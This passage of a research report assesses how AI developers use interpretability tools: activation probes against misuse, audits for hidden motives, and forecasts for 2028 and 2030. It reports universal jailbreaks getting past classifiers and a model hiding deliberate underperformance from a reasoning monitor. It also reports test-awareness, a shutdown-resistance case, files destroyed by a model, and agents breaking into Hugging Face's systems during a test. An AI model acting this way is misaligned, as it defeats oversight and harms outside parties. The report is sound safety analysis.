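Without ground truth, a broken tool is also hard to notice. An error in Coverity's early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays, a common way of storing data, for more than nine months. Some potential customers tested the commercial version by planting bugs in their own code. Interpretability researchers can similarly test a tool on a model trained to misbehave, as Anthropic's researchers did when they tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. But a tool that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise on their own.

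Interpretability also has no agreed specification, comparable to Microsoft's rules for drivers, for telling deceptive activations from honest ones. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field lacks clear signs of success, whereas new methods in most of machine learning have to beat older ones on established tests. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, about a fifth of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

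Programs usually change a little at a time, so engineers can reuse much of their earlier work. Coverity worked hard to keep developers' verdicts attached to the right reports after changes to the code or the tool. But a newly trained model may have entirely different weights, so researchers may need to train a new SAE and work out again what its features mean. Anthropic published white-box analysis of at least seven models in 2026, or about one every seven weeks.

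Rare faults make it hard to show that a tool works. Coverity could find bugs in almost any large program within a day, and this helped to sell it. Suppose one model in 20 has a dangerous hidden motive, and an interpretability method detects it 80% of the time. The chance of finding at least one such model among seven is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷ ≈ 25%

Three out of four trials would therefore find nothing, even though the method is good. A manager couldn't tell from one of these trials whether the models were safe or the method was useless. If the fault could cause a catastrophe, the method might still be well worth having, but its users would have to value it before it found anything.

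Repairs can also be much harder. Fixing a Coverity alert typically changed about four lines of a file, while retraining a model is expensive and may cause new problems. Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability will let developers correct only the part of a model responsible for a fault, but they acknowledge that this isn't yet fully practical. In the model above, a large f can leave developers with little reason to look for faults. But developers don't always need to retrain. A company can block a request that a probe flags, or correct faulty examples before the next round of training.

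### What favours interpretability

Developers of interpretability tools also have advantages that the makers of older tools lacked. Coverity had to support hundreds of customers with different build systems, usually without seeing their code. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and each has full access to its own. Orgad and colleagues count the need for weights and activations as a barrier, because the owners of leading models usually keep them private, but this prevents only outsiders from using most interpretability methods.

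Full access to a model partly makes up for the lack of a crash to reproduce. Researchers can run the model from the same point many times, change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this when it investigated why Mythos Preview destroyed files. Such an experiment can't prove what a model intended, but it gives researchers more evidence than a chart alone.

A central team can also learn to use difficult tools, so thousands of ordinary developers don't have to. Facebook sent Zoncolan's harder reports to security engineers. Google's specialists check some security and privacy results in a separate view of the code, without distracting other developers. A single model may serve millions of people, so a company can justify spending weeks on one serious finding, which few software companies would do for an ordinary bug.

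Central teams still compete with product teams for staff and time. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. People doing this work often had to fit it into product teams' schedules, which left time only for superficial checks. These studies cover many kinds of companies and include work on fairness and privacy, so they are only indirect evidence about interpretability teams at the leading AI developers.

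## Obstacles, conditions and a forecast for interpretability at AI developers

By late 2026, at least three AI developers were using detectors that read a model's activations to stop people from misusing it. Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic uses probes to detect misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a regular review of research. Anthropic's probes check both the request and the model's reply and use every layer of the model, while Google's check only the request and use a single layer. OpenAI introduced detectors in July 2026.

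### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains how the detectors work in two of its models, Sol and Terra. While the model writes an answer, classifiers check its activations for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses its output to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI reserves this process for higher-risk uses. Other activation classifiers pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and pass them to a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules.

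The whole system caught 94.8% of the dangerous material in OpenAI's biology test set and 80.6% in its cybersecurity set. OpenAI made both sets deliberately hard, so the rates in ordinary traffic could be quite different. Outsiders can't tell how much the activation classifiers contribute, because the figures also reflect the language model that makes the final decision. OpenAI doesn't report the corresponding false alarm rates.

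OpenAI relies mainly on text to find out whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. The alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its monitors on live traffic examine what the model does and the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI is still investigating whether it could use activations for this purpose. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* that OpenAI's researchers have also experimented with sparse models, which should be easier to understand because they have fewer internal connections.

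Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers whether the model's actions fit its beliefs, whether it acknowledges earlier misbehaviour, and what it says in interviews before and during deployment. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, about the first model in the family, includes tests for loss of control. Tests like these need only the model's words and actions. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights, which lets outside researchers run white-box analysis but doesn't show whether the developers do.

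Outside evaluators mostly work from text too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards with access to the exact rules, the monitor's reasoning and each classifier's output. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Ordinary users don't get this much access, but reading a model's written reasoning is not white-box analysis, which examines the model's internals.

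### Detectors on live traffic

Developers already use detectors for misuse, but it is uncertain how far they can rely on them. The main obstacle is that an attacker could find one trick that evades them every time.

Suppose a cyberattack takes three harmful steps and the system misses each one 19.4% of the time, as in OpenAI's test. If the misses were independent, all three steps would get through 0.194³, or about 0.7%, of the time. OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens or hundreds of steps, so with independent misses, success would be practically impossible. But a universal jailbreak works on many different requests without changes, so the misses are not independent.

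OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching for such jailbreaks automatically. With the safeguards off, the best one let an attacker complete 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. That fell to 10.0% with the first version of the safeguards and to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing before the launch, often within hours. Real attackers would probably need longer because they can't see the classifiers' verdicts, as AISI could. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

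False alarms are the other obstacle, and they mostly affect users. When OpenAI's system wrongly stops an answer, a customer loses work, but no engineer has to read a report. Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the newer model's checks may also interrupt legitimate work, including some that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers who lose too much work can switch to a competitor, so a developer has a reason to raise the threshold for blocking, even though it will then miss more attacks.

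A more accurate second check would relax both constraints, because the developer could lower the first detector's threshold without annoying more people. Outsiders could judge progress from two published figures: the false-alarm rate on real traffic and the time well-informed testers need to find a universal jailbreak. If that time rose from hours to months, the detectors would be greatly slowing skilled attackers as well as stopping careless ones.

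Extending the detectors from misuse to model misbehaviour is harder because labelled examples are scarce. Training could also teach a model to avoid the patterns a probe detects. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that neither Google's nor Anthropic's work on probes addresses this risk.

### Investigating a known failure

White-box investigation competes with reading a model's written reasoning and training data. Google's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown from its written reasoning, and Anthropic traced some of Mythos Preview's destructive behaviour with a text search of the training data. Reading needs no special software and hardly any training. Orgad and colleagues observe that people outside the field rarely adopt methods that require deep knowledge of a model's internals, especially when simpler ones exist. They also cite a benchmark in which instructions or further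 training were often better than interpretability methods at changing a model's behaviour.

Interpretability work also has to be fast. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart. At that pace, an investigative tool that took three months to prepare for each model would always be at least one model behind. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model, which is practical because the classifiers are small.

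However, reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something else. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, had an even chance of solving competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

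In another test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The models were following instructions, so this shows that Astra can hide deliberate mistakes, not that it would do so unprompted. But in a different test, Astra wrote much less reasoning after merely being told about a monitor. Monitors that also see a model's actions did far better in several tests, but they can't easily distinguish a deliberate mistake from an honest one.

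OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond some unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, developers will need another source of evidence about why a model failed, and activations are the obvious candidate. Developers might then take up white-box investigation for the same reason Amazon's engineers took up TLA+.

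A good public sign would be an incident report that gives a finding about the model's internals, what the developer changed as a result, and the failure rate before and after. OpenAI had an incident suited to such a report when some of its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* describes a response of stronger isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. These precautions are sensible whatever the cause, but they don't explain why the agents broke in.

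### Evidence that a model has no hidden fault

Finding a cause is much easier than showing that there is nothing to find. Suppose again that one model in 20 has a dangerous hidden motive. If an audit detects such motives with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result still has one is

0.05 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.05 × d)

If d is 80%, a clean result lowers the risk from 5% to about 1%, which would be well worth having. If d is 13%, roughly the success rate of Anthropic's auditing agents when they had an NLA but no training data to search, the risk falls only to 4.4%. That 13% comes from one planted fault in an older model, so it may be far from the rate in a real audit, which nobody knows.

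Measuring an audit's miss rate would take many trials. To be 95% confident that an audit misses fewer than 5% of faults, researchers would have to plant 59 faults and see the audit find all of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That result would apply only to planted faults.

Another obstacle is that researchers have identified only some of the concepts a model contains. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, they had found about 3%. If most of a model's concepts are missing from the list, the absence of an active "deception" feature is only weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive. A concept of graders was apparently missing when Anthropic examined Mythos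 Preview. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks of this research.

Developers need such evidence more as models get better at recognising tests. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had little time. The May and June edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* also highlights a finding that training data describing monitors or test designs can make models evade monitors and score as safer.

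A clean result can be trusted only if the tool's miss rate is known. People who didn't build the tool must measure that rate, using faults that the investigators don't know about in advance. Even then, a clean result could only reduce the risk by a stated amount. Outsiders should look for developers that announce, before examining a model, which white-box result would stop its release. A developer that can't name such a result isn't using the analysis as evidence of safety, even if it publishes the analysis at length.

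### Who gains from looking

Competition gives developers a reason to release quickly, but they sometimes delay anyway. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In that case, another company had suffered harm, and OpenAI's framework required protections for a model with Astra's hacking ability. An unexplained pattern in the activations would be a weaker reason to delay. The person who reports it may have to tell hundreds of colleagues to wait without being able to show that anything is wrong.

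Legal liability could either discourage companies from examining their models or encourage them to do so. A company that records signs of deception and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, which is a reason not to look. But if competitors routinely examine their models, a company that doesn't may seem negligent after an accident. This risk becomes a strong incentive only once the methods work well enough for a court to expect companies to use them.

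Customers may pay for some interpretability work. Amodei said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that value explanations. He cited mortgage lending, where the law requires them. But a lender wants an acceptable reason for a single decision, so a tool built for such customers won't necessarily help find a hidden motive in a model.

Amodei opposed laws requiring companies to examine their models' internals, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what such laws should ask for. He preferred a rule that developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic would have to obey any such rule, so it has an interest in a light one, but the argument is sound because lawmakers, unlike aviation authorities, would have no written requirements to check a model's internals against.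 If a law simply required "white-box testing", a company could comply by running one probe and reporting the result.

Required disclosure would still be useful, because companies now choose what to report. If each one had to give its detectors' false-alarm rates and say which internal findings had changed a model, buyers and regulators could at least compare the companies. Researchers face a similar incentive problem. Orgad and colleagues complain that journals and conferences reward new methods, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". They propose judging interpretability by whether it changes people's decisions, which would also be a good test of a system card.

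### Published forecasts and two research programmes

In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 date is a target, so missing it wouldn't prove his longer-term forecast wrong.

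The target now looks very unlikely. Anthropic can now put activations into words in a way that was not possible when Amodei wrote, and its tools have explained several real failures. But the published audits failed most of the time without documents to search, and nobody has measured how many naturally occurring problems the tools miss. The later forecast is much more plausible, because AI agents already do much of the routine work in Anthropic's investigations and are improving quickly. However, the models being examined are also becoming more capable, and Amodei worried that interpretability might not keep up.

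The choice between practical and ambitious research affects these forecasts. Google DeepMind's team takes the practical approach, but the argument for ambitious research is that tests on specific tasks can't answer every question. Orgad and colleagues mostly argue for practical tests, but they also say that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns a model's goals as well as its behaviour. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, and say it isn't clear that current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

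The disagreement is smaller when each use is considered separately. Practical research is enough for detectors, and probably for most investigations, since an investigator needs only a good lead that other evidence can confirm. Showing that a model has no hidden fault requires something closer to complete understanding, which practical research may never provide. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic's work on a method called the Jacobian lens found that models carry out multi-step reasoning through a fairly small set of concepts that can be put into words. This is encouraging because, if it holds for future models, researchers may be able to follow a model's plan without understanding the other billion concepts. But models also do some processing automatically, outside this set, and a fault could be hidden there.

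### Predictions for 2028 and 2030

The probabilities below are subjective estimates made for this report in December 2026. Each prediction counts as correct only if public documents confirm it by the end of the year given.

| Prediction | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer other than Google, Anthropic and OpenAI says it runs activation detectors on live traffic | 80% | 90% |
| A developer says it uses activations to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, not misuse, on live traffic | 50% | 70% |
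| A developer credits a white-box finding with a repair and gives the failure rate before and after | 60% | 80% |
| A developer says a white-box finding delayed, restricted or stopped a release | 25% | 45% |
| In a blind test on at least 20 models with different planted faults, white-box investigators find more than half and clearly outperform investigators without the tools | 20% | 40% |
| A developer commits in advance to a specific white-box result that would block a release | 12% | 25% |
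| A law in the EU, the US or China makes a specific test of a model's internals a condition of release | 4% | 10% |

**More developers with detectors.** Probes cost little to run, and three companies have already shown that they work at scale. The main doubt is whether another company will publicly say it uses them. The estimate would fall if language models became so cheap to run that using a probe instead saved almost no money.

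**Detectors for misbehaviour.** OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's work with tools, so it could add an activation detector to that monitoring, and the decline of written reasoning gives it a reason to do so. The lack of labelled examples lowers the estimate. A published case in which activations revealed sabotage that a text monitor had missed would raise it considerably. If developers found a way to make written reasoning trustworthy again, they would need the detector less.

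Anthropic has already said that white-box monitoring led it to fix some problems in training, so it would only have to publish the figures to report a measured repair. Simpler methods could prevent this if they keep finding the cause first, because the developer would then credit them instead.

Developers do delay model releases, but usually because of something the model did. If white-box analysis finds a serious problem inside a model, developers will probably look for matching behaviour, and they may then attribute the delay to that behaviour. If an accident occurred after white-box analysis had revealed the risk, developers would find the next warning much harder to ignore.

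**A successful blind test.** Finding half the faults may be easier than outperforming investigators without white-box tools. Those investigators will also have better AI agents by 2028, so the tools have to improve faster than ordinary questioning does. The estimate would rise if auditing agents with NLAs began to succeed in most runs on a current model. It would fall if new models learned to hide planted faults from both groups of investigators.

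A developer can't sensibly commit to a threshold in advance without knowing the method's error rate, so such a commitment depends heavily on the blind test. Coverity's customers also showed that a strict gate can discourage people from improving the check behind it. A developer might still adopt a narrow rule, such as a limit on how much worse a model behaves when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic has already run that experiment, and it produces a number that can be compared with a limit.

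For **a legal requirement**, legislators need a test they can name, and certifiers need a reason to trust it. Neither exists yet, and laws take years to write and apply. A voluntary commitment, such as signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, would not count. The estimate would rise sharply if a blind test succeeded and a hidden fault then caused a major accident, because lawmakers would have a reason to act and something specific to require.
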